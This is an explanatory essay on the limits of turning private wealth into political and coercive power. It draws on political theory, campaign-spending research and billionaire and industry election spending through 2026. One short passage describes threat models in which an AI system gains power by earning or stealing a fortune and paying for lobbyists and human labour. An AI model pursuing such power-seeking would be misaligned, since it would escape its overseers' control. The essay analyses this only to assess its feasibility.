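# Limits on converting private wealth into political and coercive power

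## What does it mean to turn money into power?

Turning private wealth into power means using money to decide what a government does or to make other people obey. Money buys goods easily, but it buys votes, laws, offices and soldiers only in part, and how much a given sum buys varies by country and occasion.

Conversion here means using one resource to obtain another. Political power is the ability to decide or change what a government does. Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it. The two overlap, since governments command police and armies, but someone can have one without the other. A trade association that gets a tariff rewritten has political power but no coercive power, while a gang leader who collects protection money from shopkeepers has coercive power over them but may have no say in any law.

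*The Concept of Power* (Robert Dahl, 1957) treats power as a relation between people. Roughly, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A person's money is theirs regardless of whom they deal with, but by this definition they have power only over certain people and on certain matters. A sum that settles one matter may therefore be useless on another.

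### Four things money might buy

Election results are hard to buy because most of the voters who decide them receive none of the money. A donor can pay for advertisements, staff and door-knocking, but opponents are spending too, and thousands or millions of voters then choose freely by secret ballot.

A handful of officials can often deliver what a buyer wants from government, such as a law, a contract, a licence or a decision not to investigate. But each official also answers to colleagues, voters, courts and others who pay them, and the next legislature may repeal a clause that the buyer got into this year's bill.

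People can use money to buy public office for themselves or for someone they choose. French kings, for example, sold judgeships openly until the Revolution. Wealth can also help people enter politics without a bribe, by giving them the free time for it. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) distinguished people who live for politics from people who live off it, and observed that where political work brings no income, only those with private means can devote their lives to it.

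Money can buy armed force in the form of bodyguards, a hired company of soldiers, or the loyalty of somebody else's army. Unlike most workers, the people being paid are armed, so if they dislike their wages, they can use force against the buyer as well as quit.

Getting one of these does not guarantee the others. A senator may vote against the donor who paid for the campaign, and generals may ignore a minister. Weber's portrait of the American party boss illustrates how much work it takes to combine them. The boss was a political entrepreneur who delivered votes at his own risk. He taxed the salaries of officials who owed him their posts, took bribes from people who wanted to break the law undisturbed, and received money from financial magnates, who would not entrust it to anyone who had to account for it in public. The magnates evidently could not buy votes directly. They needed a man with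 his own network, and Weber adds that this man sought power for its own sake as well as for money, so he was never simply their employee.

### Does politics have a currency?

Fungibility is how readily a resource useful in one area can be used in another. Money in a market is about as fungible as a resource can be. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin argued that politics has no equivalent of money. In his example, the owner of an oil field has little trouble turning it into a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. There is no common unit of value for the two and no market in which to exchange them.

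Baldwin, writing about states soon after the Vietnam War, argued that a resource's value depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. In the wrong setting, an asset can become a handicap. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack, for example, would guarantee his own defeat. Observers tended to blame clumsiness or lack of will for the strongest country in the world losing to a much weaker one in Vietnam. Baldwin thought the loser's resources were instead unsuited to the conflict, like a fine bridge hand in a game of poker.

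He also complained that explanations from skill and will can never be proved wrong. An analyst who has overestimated an actor's strength can always say afterwards that the actor did not really try. Similarly, if a billionaire spends a fortune on an election and loses, it is easy to say that the money would have worked if someone more skilled had spent it, and hard to think what evidence would refute that claim.

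Baldwin still expected money to rank high among the political resources that can influence most people in most situations, along with time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises. Converting money into power is difficult because votes, statutes and obedience have no set prices.

In an earlier article, *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin explained why the missing price tags matter. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good has 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good, which makes about 125 billion exchange rates. Once people agree to state all values in terms of a single good, they need only 499,999 prices. Politics has no such common unit. People can count soldiers and votes as easily as pigs or dollars, but they have never agreed how many votes a soldier is worth. Political exchange therefore stays close to barter, and its terms are vague because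 the parties often leave their obligations unstated. A donor who expected a tax cut, for example, cannot sue if none follows.

Baldwin's main target in 1971 was the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who in 1963 had described power as a medium "directly parallel in logical structure, though very different substantively, to money". In Parsons's account, citizens usually give a government general support, and it takes on general responsibility in return. He held that a complex polity could not run on political barter, in which citizens trade support for individual decisions. He also likened leaders to bankers. Banks increase the supply of money by lending out much of what their depositors leave with them. Similarly, a government can get more done by taking on more commitments than it could honour all at once, as long as its supporters do not all demand what they are owed at the same time.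 Parsons saw physical force as backing power in the way that gold once backed banknotes.

Baldwin argued that trading general support for general responsibility was still barter, only in bulk. A medium of exchange also needs a standard of value, which power does not provide. Nor can people with authority use it wherever they like. A police officer has authority only within the job, and in Western democracies even a chief executive's authority is fairly narrow. The closest things to political money that Baldwin could find were titles, badges, uniforms and votes. He suspected that the limits on their use safeguard limited government, and that membership of the ruling party in a totalitarian state works much more like cash.

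Other critics focused on what Parsons had left out. François Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that power, unlike money, creates a hierarchy between people, and that power rests on control of force before any law recognises it. Anthony Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, objected that Parsons mostly set aside the main disputes about coercion.

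If Parsons was right, a rich person needs to turn money into power only once, and can then use that power to get a tariff, an ambassadorship or a regiment. If Baldwin was right, each requires a new bargain with different people, and the price of one is a poor guide to the price of the next. Baldwin's view seems the better starting point. He offered it as a working assumption, to be corrected wherever there is evidence that power is fungible, and he considered one-party states a good place to look for such evidence.

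### Wealth as a claim that the state enforces

Money also differs from weapons as a source of power. A rifle fires whether or not a court recognises its owner, but most large fortunes consist of claims that other people must uphold. A share is an entry in a register that entitles its holder to part of a company's profits and usually to a vote at its meetings. A bank deposit is a debt that the bank owes. A title deed to land is valuable because a court will, if necessary, send officers to remove anyone else. Without registrars, judges and officers, the owner of $100 billion would have only some paper and whatever he could personally guard.

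The officers are backed by what Weber took to define the modern state, its successful claim to the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". Other institutions and individuals may use force only so far as the state permits. This includes private guards, who work in most countries and outnumber the police in some. In Weber's account, monarchs created the monopoly by expropriating people who had owned their own means of warfare and administration, much as capitalist firms squeezed out independent producers. Before that, a rich man could own coercive power outright, including a castle and retainers, whereas a rich person today owns legal claims that the state's officers enforce.

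Anyone who uses a fortune against a state needs that state's registrars and judges to keep recognising them as the fortune's owner, and states have sometimes refused.

This dependence matters little to a donor who wants a favour from the government and has no quarrel with it. An owner can also spread claims across several countries, so that no single government can reach them all. And the state's monopoly on force depends on obedience. Weber wrote that rulers hold their staff by material reward and social honour, and that the fear of losing these ultimately binds the staff to them. A ruler who cannot pay his soldiers has a monopoly in law but not in practice, and a private fortune may buy much more power in his country.

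### Fortunes beside budgets

On 1 December 2026, Forbes put the fortune of Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX and runs Tesla, at $890 billion. Jeff Bezos of Amazon was second with $377 billion, and Larry Page of Google was third with $244 billion. The ten richest people together held $2.8 trillion, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). The Swiss bank UBS counted more than 3,300 billionaires worldwide, with $19.7 trillion between them, as reported in CNN الاقتصادية's *عدد المليارديرات في العالم 2026.. كم تبلغ ثرواتهم؟* (2026).

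The table compares Musk's $890 billion with the spending of a large, a medium and a small state. The state figures are round numbers for 2024 and cover central government only.

| State | Government spending in a year | How long $890 billion would last | Military spending in a year | How long $890 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.8 trillion | 7 weeks | $1 trillion | 11 months |
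| Poland | $210 billion | 4 years | $38 billion | 23 years |
| Estonia | $19 billion | 47 years | $1.5 billion | about 600 years |

On paper, the richest person alive could fund Estonia's armed forces for centuries, but the American government for only one to two months. All the world's billionaires together could fund the American government for just under three years.

Comparing a fortune with a government's annual budget overstates what the fortune can buy, because taxpayers refill the budget every year and a fortune can be spent only once. Someone who wants to keep spending indefinitely can spend only the return. At 4 percent above inflation, $890 billion brings in about $36 billion a year, slightly less than Poland spends on its military. Poland also has barracks, tanks and trained officers that it paid for long ago.

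The stock is also not cash, and its value can change quickly. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) puts Musk's fortune at $1.32 trillion on 16 June, soon after SpaceX first sold shares to the public, $957 billion eight days later, $683.6 billion at the start of August, and $1.04 trillion in early October. The drop over those eight days in June was more than nine times Poland's yearly military spending.

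A large holder who sells shares quickly pushes the price down, partly because there are only so many buyers at the original price and partly because other investors wonder what the seller knows. Suppose the owner of $890 billion in shares sells a tenth of them, and the price falls steadily by a fifth during the sale. The sale raises about $80 billion, but the remaining shares lose about $160 billion in value, and the buyers now hold some of the owner's votes. Borrowing against the shares avoids the sale, but if the price falls, the lender can demand more collateral or repayment.

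How much all this matters depends on what the money is meant to buy. A billion dollars is an enormous sum in most elections, but only about 0.11 percent of Musk's fortune. If someone that rich spends a billion dollars on an election and loses, a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. But almost no one could afford an army capable of fighting a large state's.

How well money converts into power also matters for predictions about artificial intelligence. In some accounts, an AI system gains power by earning or stealing a fortune, then paying for computers, lawyers, lobbyists and people willing to do physical work. A related worry is that the owners of AI companies might become richer than any private party before them and use their wealth in the same way. If money converts poorly, an AI system could become very rich and still be unable to get a law passed or a police force to stand aside.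 It would also need a person or a company to hold the fortune on its behalf, since present law does not let an AI system own property.

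## How many votes does campaign spending buy?

The candidate who spends more wins about 90 percent of races for the US House of Representatives, but the spending does not necessarily cause the win. Donors who want access to officeholders give to candidates they expect to win, and an able candidate attracts both money and votes. Most House seats are also safe for one party, and there a well-funded incumbent beats a challenger who would have lost however much they spent. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that candidates spend a combined $500,000 or so in safe seats and more than $2.5 million in toss-up seats, and that the bigger spender wins less and less often in competitive districts.

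Incumbents also distort the raw figures. A member who expects an easy win hardly campaigns, while one in trouble raises as much as possible, so higher-spending incumbents often do worse. Milyo (2013) reports in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition* that early regressions made challengers' money look powerful and incumbents' money look useless or even harmful. A late surprise alone could produce this pattern, because donors hold back while the incumbent seems safe, then give to both sides once the race tightens.

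### The same two candidates, again

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, studied House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' charm and competence and the district change little between such races, so Levitt compared the change in each candidate's spending with the change in the result. He estimated that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect found in earlier studies, and concluded that spending matters extremely little, whichever candidate does it. Milyo reports that the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that they held up when he included more years and more controls.

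Rematches cannot settle how many votes spending buys, because something besides spending may have changed between the two elections. If a scandal has weakened the incumbent, the challenger will raise more money and win more votes, but the money may not have caused the gain in votes.

In *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes* (1998), Alan Gerber looked for factors that affect how much a Senate candidate spends but don't otherwise influence the vote, such as the candidate's personal wealth and spending in the race for the state's other Senate seat. He found that a dollar wins about as many votes for an incumbent as for a challenger, and that the incumbent's usual spending advantage is worth about 6 percent of the vote in an average race. His estimates depend on wealth helping candidates only by paying for their campaigns, but rich candidates may also be better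 known or better connected.

Thomas Stratmann (2009) compared House races within the same district over time and adjusted for large differences in advertising costs between districts. He too found small effects.

All three used roughly the same equation:

V = a + b ln(S) − b ln(R) + other influences

Here V is the candidate's percentage of the vote, S is the candidate's spending, R is the rival's spending, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so raising spending from $1 million to $2 million adds as many points as raising it from $10 million to $20 million. The researchers disagree about the size of b.

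Milyo applied the three estimates to the 76 closest House races of 2012. At the time, a political action committee could give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. In those races, that sum would have bought between 0.001 and 0.007 percentage points of the vote, or two to fourteen votes at a turnout of 200,000. A million dollars would have bought a challenger between 0.18 and 1.3 points. These figures might be too low if campaigns have become more effective since the elections on which the three estimates are based.

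Milyo had also studied sudden changes in how much incumbents could raise, such as when they joined a powerful committee. Those who joined such committees spent significantly more but did no better with voters.

### Leaflets, phone calls and doorsteps

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by having a campaign contact a random part of a list of voters, then comparing how the contacted and uncontacted voters choose. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such field experiments and added nine of their own, which they ran in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. In general elections, the average effect on which candidate people supported was zero.

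Randomisation rules out the possibility that contact works but the two sides' efforts cancel out, because opponents do not know which voters are in which group and so cannot aim a reply at the contacted ones alone.

Kalla and Broockman think the party label is the main reason that campaign contact changes few votes late in a general election. By the last weeks, voters have already heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and they can infer most of the rest from the label beside a candidate's name. In primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by, the same methods did change votes. Contact months before a general election also changed people's preferences at first, but the effect had usually faded by election day.

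*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), a brief on the same research, describes one exception that a rich campaign could exploit. Working America ran trial experiments early in the year to find groups of voters who responded, then sent its canvassers to them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. But the approach is expensive, and some elections seem to have no such groups.

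A campaign that persuades nobody can still gain votes by canvassing only its supporters, because canvassing does increase turnout. The experiments also tested methods one at a time, and none tested an AI chatbot. Milyo points out that measuring a leaflet's effect does not show what a campaign would do with another million dollars.

### Television

Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of television advertising was also zero, but they had less evidence on it, and studies designed to measure television's effects find larger ones. In *Campaign Finance*, a review of the field, Weschle describes an experiment in which Gerber and colleagues worked with a candidate for governor to assign about $2 million of advertising at random. The advertising shifted voters' preferences a lot, but not for long. *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* says such effects last from a few days to a couple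 of weeks, so a candidate who gains a lead through advertising in August will have to pay for most of it again in October.

American campaigns buy television airtime by market, and each market is a group of counties. Neighbouring counties with similar voters can lie in different markets, so people in one may see far more advertisements than people in the other for reasons unrelated to the voters themselves. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared such counties in the presidential campaigns of 2004 to 2012. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout. But when one side's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that advantage typically varies, its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage point.

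Half a point can decide a close election. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush ran twice as many advertisements as Al Gore. Spenkuch told Pavlus, in *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, that if the two had advertised equally, Bush would have lost about 2 percent of the vote relative to Gore, and therefore the presidency. The estimate applies results from later elections to 2000, but the official margin in Florida was only 537 votes, so a far smaller effect would have been enough to change the outcome, as would many other factors.

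In a 2022 study included in Weschle's review, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw extended the comparison to other offices. They used county borders and changes in advertising and votes over time. One airing of an advertisement had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the House and the Senate as in a presidential race, and 10 to 19 times as much in other statewide races, such as those for attorney general or treasurer.

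The likely reason is that voters know less about these candidates. By November almost everyone has an opinion about the presidential candidates, but a thirty-second advertisement may be all a voter hears about a candidate for state treasurer. Presidential candidates also advertise so heavily that one more airing adds little. Someone who wants to buy influence through television therefore gets the most for their money in elections for less powerful offices, although a state attorney general still has considerable power over companies.

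Researchers disagree about how the advertisements work. An earlier version of Spenkuch and Toniatti's *Political Advertising and Election Outcomes* attributes most of the effect to changes in who votes, while Sides and his co-authors found mostly persuasion. That finding is harder to reconcile with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero persuasive effect. Scale may explain part of the difference, because studies of whole television markets cover millions of voters and can detect a shift of half a percentage point, which a single experiment with leaflets would usually miss.

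### Changing the rules

Money also affects who runs, and experiments on individual voters cannot detect that. Researchers have therefore studied laws that changed how much candidates could spend.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, partly on the view that a candidate's funds reflect existing support. If so, lifting the limits should not have changed any results. Harvey (2019), in *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?*, tested this on the 26 states whose own limits fell with the ruling. Between 1974 and 1976, the average Republican share of the vote in those states rose by almost 5 percentage points for state legislatures. In races for governor it rose by almost 4 points. Both shares stayed level in the other states. More Republicans and fewer Democrats ran for the legislatures in the affected states, which probably explains some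 of the gain, since a party gets no votes where it has no candidate.

Harvey could not observe the spending because few states kept usable records, so some of the effect may have come from money that nobody spent. A candidate who can raise unlimited sums may deter rivals without buying any advertisements. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the Court's view that money only follows support. The later *Citizens United* ruling (2010) ended state bans on independent expenditures by corporations, and Weschle reports that this raised Republican candidates' chances of winning by 3 to 4 percentage points.

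France provides a cleaner comparison. Since 1995, candidates for departmental councils (roughly, county councils) in districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants have faced a spending cap. The state also repays them up to half the cap if they get more than 5 percent of the vote. Smaller districts have neither rule. *The Impact of Campaign Finance Rules on Candidate Selection and Electoral Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) compared districts just above and just below the threshold. Above it, incumbents were 14.5 percentage points less likely to return to office. The previous runner-up's chances of winning were 5.2 points higher, and those of candidates who had not stood last time were 9.2 points higher.

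To find out which rule was responsible, Broberg and colleagues studied the 1992 and 1994 elections, when the cap already applied but the state did not yet repay candidates, and found no effect. Few candidates had been spending up to the cap, whereas repayment led challengers to spend money they would not otherwise have risked. The left gained most because its candidates had been receiving less than half as much in private donations as those on the right.

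The same rules had no visible effect on French municipal elections. The January 2025 revision of *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* attributes this partly to the proportional voting system and partly to diminishing returns, since municipal candidates were already spending more.

In Brazil, by contrast, spending caps affected election results. For the 2016 mayoral elections, the country based each town's cap on the most that any candidate there had spent in 2012. Towns where that maximum was just below 142,857 reais got a cap of 108,039 reais, and towns just above that line got a cap about a quarter higher. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, in the online appendix to *Money and Politics*, estimate that the higher cap raised incumbents' chances of re-election by 12 to 18 percentage points, whether or not they had relied heavily on corporate donations in 2012. Higher caps also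 led to fewer and wealthier candidates.

Avis and colleagues explain the missing candidates with a model in which a candidate's chance of winning equals his or her share of all candidates' total campaign effort, Y. Suppose winning is worth 1, and each real a candidate spends adds *a* units of effort and costs the candidate *c*. The first real then raises the chance of winning by about a/Y, so running is worthwhile only if a/Y is greater than c, or equivalently if a/c is greater than Y. A higher cap lets the best-funded candidates push Y up, and the candidates with the lowest a/c drop out.

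Looser caps help incumbents, even though challengers often get more votes for a given sum. Weschle explains this by separating the effect of one more dollar from the effect of total spending. An incumbent who gets fewer votes per dollar can still gain more votes overall by raising much more money.

### The price of a vote in France and Britain

France also banned corporate donations to candidates in 1995, and an early election in 1997 took many candidates by surprise. Some had depended heavily on corporate donations, while others in the same party had not. In *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020) found that candidates who lost more corporate money spent less and did worse than their party colleagues. This is evidence that at least part of the link between spending and votes is causal.

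They then estimated how much a candidate would have to spend to gain one more vote in French legislative and British general elections since the 1990s. The price ranged from €2 to €93, depending on the party, the year and the country. Candidates of extreme parties paid up to ten times as much per vote as others. Far-right campaigns gained more votes for the same spending in districts where voting for the far right carried less stigma, so the price seems to depend partly on a party's reputation.

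These prices are low compared with American ones, and Bekkouche and colleagues think that diminishing returns explain part of the gap. French and British candidates spend little and cannot buy television advertisements, so extra spending still wins them more votes than it would if they were already spending heavily. Legal limits also keep them from buying many votes at these low prices. In 2017, a candidate in an urban British constituency with 70,000 voters could spend up to £12,900. Britain lets donors give parties unlimited amounts, but the parties must spend the money on national campaigning or count it towards the local candidate's limit.

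Cagé and Dewitte (2025), in *It Takes Money to Make MPs*, followed British candidates from 1857 to 2017. The average candidate spent about 27 times a household's yearly earnings in the 1860s and 1870s, compared with 0.18 times in recent elections. Yet the link between spending and votes grew stronger from the 1880s until the last decades of the twentieth century. It then weakened suddenly in the early 2000s, to about the same level as in the notoriously corrupt Victorian elections.

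Cagé and Dewitte compared the same candidates across elections and constituencies and found that a candidate whose share of the constituency's spending is one percentage point higher gets about 1.1 percent more votes. For someone with 15,000 votes, that is 165 more. They do not present this as an exact causal estimate, since a candidate may become more popular and better funded at the same time. Their evidence is stronger on what makes spending matter more. Between 1976 and 1980 the government stopped licensing new local radio stations. Votes depended more on differences in spending in constituencies that had gained a station just before the freeze than in those that had to wait. Candidates could not advertise on the radio, so Cagé and Dewitte think that local coverage amplified what the campaigns were doing.

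### Pricing a seat

The American estimates allow a rough calculation of what it costs to change who wins. In a House district with 200,000 voters, if turnout stays the same, a challenger heading for a 51–49 defeat has to win over slightly more than 2,000 of the incumbent's voters, and one heading for a 65–35 defeat has to win over slightly more than 30,000. The table uses Milyo's figures for what an extra $1 million does for a challenger in a competitive race, and assumes that every vote costs the same.

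| Estimate | Votes from $1 million | Cost per vote | Close district | Lopsided district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | 350 | $2,800 | $5.7 million | $85 million |
| Stratmann | 1,400 | $710 | $1.4 million | $21 million |
| Gerber | 2,600 | $380 | $760,000 | $11 million |

Later votes cost more than earlier ones, so although a billionaire could afford even the lopsided district at these prices, winning it would actually cost more. Stratmann's estimate, the middle one, implies that b in the equation is about 3.1. The average challenger in Milyo's competitive races had about $3.9 million in support, including spending by outside groups. To gain one point, the challenger has to multiply that by e^(1/3.1), or 1.38, which takes another $1.5 million, so diminishing returns hardly matter in the close district. To gain 15 points, the challenger has to multiply it by e^(15/3.1), or about 126, which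 takes almost $500 million more.

Challengers in safe seats usually start with much less. From a base of $100,000, a 126-fold increase is only $12.6 million, because the first dollars have such a large effect in the equation. Both figures far exceed spending in the races used for the estimate, so neither is very reliable.

The first dollars do seem to matter, though. The Institute for Free Speech (2009), which opposes limits on political spending, counted more than 5,000 challengers for House seats between 1972 and 2006. About half spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won, in 1974. Voters will not elect someone they have never heard of, although many of these candidates surely raised so little because donors could see they would lose.

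These estimates assume that the incumbent does not respond. Suppose instead that the incumbent in the close district, who starts with about $4.6 million, matches every extra dollar. After each side has added $1.5 million, the challenger has gained about 270 votes instead of 2,000. As both budgets grow, the ratio between them approaches one, and the challenger's total gain approaches 3.1 × ln(4.6/3.9), or about half a point. The challenger needs a full point, so no amount of money is enough. In the lopsided district, if the incumbent starts with $400,000 and the challenger with $100,000, matching keeps the gain below 4.3 of the 15 points needed. The incumbent can only do this with donors able to match the challenger's backer, and the richer that backer is, the fewer such donors there are.

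## What happens when billionaires and industries spend without limit?

In 2026, American law lets one person give a candidate for Congress or president at most $3,500 per election, but a rich person has two ways around this limit. Candidates can spend as much of their own money as they like under *Buckley v. Valeo*. Anyone else can give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not give to candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court extended the reasoning of *Citizens United* to groups that make only independent expenditures, which support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

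OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, estimated that 100 individuals supplied 64 percent of outside groups' spending in the 2026 elections (cited in Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*).

### Candidates who pay for themselves

In *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006), Jennifer Steen found that candidates who paid for their own campaigns usually lost, and that their own money brought in fewer votes per dollar than money they raised from others. Fundraising forces candidates to win people over, and donors often go on to volunteer or recruit their friends. Part of the gap also arises because self-funders tend to be newcomers, since experienced politicians with loyal supporters rarely need to use their savings. But Steen also found that a rich candidate discourages strong rivals from entering the primary, an advantage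 that votes per dollar doesn't measure.

Michael Bloomberg, who made his fortune selling financial data, won three elections for mayor of New York largely with his own money. In the third, in 2009, he spent about $109 million against an opponent who had less than a tenth as much, and won by under five points. He entered the Democratic presidential primary in November 2019 and spent more than $1 billion in about 100 days. His advertising seemed to work at first, and by mid-February he had about 15 percent in national polls without having appeared in a debate. In his first debate, the other candidates attacked his record on policing and his treatment of female employees, and his rise soon stopped. He won only American Samoa and finished with about 2.5 million votes, having spent roughly $400 for each.

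Self-funded candidates sometimes win. J. B. Pritzker spent about $170 million of his own money to become governor of Illinois in 2018, but he was a Democrat in a Democratic state in a good year for his party. Meg Whitman, a Republican, spent about $144 million of her own money running for governor of California in 2010 and lost by 13 points.

Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire, had no such advantage in Georgia's 2026 Republican primary for governor, where President Trump had endorsed his opponent, Burt Jones. Jackson came second in the first round, but nearly a third of voters had chosen candidates who didn't reach the runoff, and he won it. *The cost to overcome a Trump endorsement?* (Cooper, Bedayn and Parwani, 2026) reports that his campaign spent more than $100 million, mostly his own money. Campaigning also changes votes more easily in a primary than in a November election.

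### Musk in three elections

Elon Musk spent about $291 million on the 2024 elections, most of it through America PAC, a super PAC he founded to help Trump. Trump won and put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff and spending across federal agencies. Few donors have gained so much authority so soon after an election, but Musk held it only as long as Trump allowed. Days after leaving in May 2025, he denounced Trump's tax and spending bill and threatened to unseat the Republicans who voted for it. Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Congress passed the bill within weeks.

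It is also unclear how much the $291 million contributed to Trump's victory. Governing parties lost votes in almost every rich democracy that held an election in 2024, and Trump was running against the governing party.

Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on the April 2025 election for one seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Their candidate lost by ten points after Democrats made Musk a central issue in the race. The next month, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending.

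By 14 October 2026 Elon Musk had given $445.6 million to Republican causes for that year's elections, nearly three times as much as the next donor, and other tallies reach $474 million. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, reports that more than $200 million of it went towards electing Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas. Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, to whom Musk had given $5.5 million, also lost, and Democrats took both houses of Congress.

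The spending was only about 0.05 percent of Musk's fortune, but it was the most any donor had ever spent on one round of elections. It failed to hold a seat in a state Trump had carried by double digits two years earlier.

Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter of 2026, against Paxton's $18 million. Musk could give Paxton's campaign only a few thousand dollars directly, and the money he gave to super PACs bought less airtime per dollar than Talarico's. In the 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rate, while super PACs pay whatever the station can get.

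This evidence doesn't show how many votes the $200 million moved. Paxton might have lost by more without it. Donors send money where they fear losing, so expensive races include many that were already going badly. 2026 was also a good year for Democrats, and Republicans lost Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina too. The Texas result does show that the money moved too few votes to close the gap Paxton would have faced without it.

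The pattern was similar in New York City's 2025 primary, which had nothing to do with Musk or the national swing. Super PACs spent $46 million on it. They failed in most of the competitive races where they invested heavily, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). The city matches small donations with public money at up to eight to one, so fewer candidates lack the money to make themselves known.

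### Crypto's 74 wins out of 74

An industry can spread its money over many races, so its record is easier to judge than one billionaire's bet. Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divides the races by how close they were. Where Fairshake backed a clear or likely favourite, its side won all 74 races. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

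If Fairshake's candidates in those 18 races each had an even chance of winning, it would have done at least that well 41 percent of the time. Its record is therefore compatible with the money having no effect, but also with a moderate effect if Fairshake often backed candidates who were slightly behind.

The most expensive loss was in Ohio. In 2024, Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who favoured strict rules for crypto, and took credit when he lost. In 2026 he ran for the state's other seat and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him.

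The two races resemble the rematches that Levitt studied, though Brown had a different opponent each time. Brown's better result is much more likely to have come from voters turning towards the Democrats than from the extra $24 million of hostile spending. The same reasoning makes Fairshake's claim about 2024 doubtful, because Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year and Brown lost by fewer than four.

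The industry did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million its super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. In November, Fairshake lost three of its four competitive races. The difference fits Kalla and Broockman's results for primaries, although Fairshake may just have been better at picking strong candidates within a party than at predicting which party would win.

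### The fight over Alex Bores

People in the AI industry funded two super PAC networks with opposite aims in the same elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stricter safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for a House seat in Manhattan.

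Press reports give different totals for each side, mostly because they count different committees. Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against Bores through a committee called Think Big, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker page based on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13.1 million from Public First in support of Bores, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million. Other committees that favour AI regulation, including You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, also backed him, bringing the total in his favour to about $19 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. AI money therefore favoured Bores by more than two to one.

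Much of it came late. About two weeks before the vote, the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) showed a running total of $6.5 million for Think Big. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the main committee supporting Bores, had reported only $3.9 million to the FEC. By then, voters had been watching attacks on him for months.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him, so the AI networks were not the only big spenders. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

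The networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most they spent on one was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters may have held the source of the money against her, but Democrats also gained seats in several other states.

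### California's billionaire tax

Billionaires did better when they spent against a tax on themselves. Proposition 40, on California's November 2026 ballot, would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion, mostly to fund healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that opponents spent $378.4 million, including money for two rival measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, contributed about $102 million to the opposition. The opposition's entire budget was a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars that the state's budget analysts thought the tax could raise.

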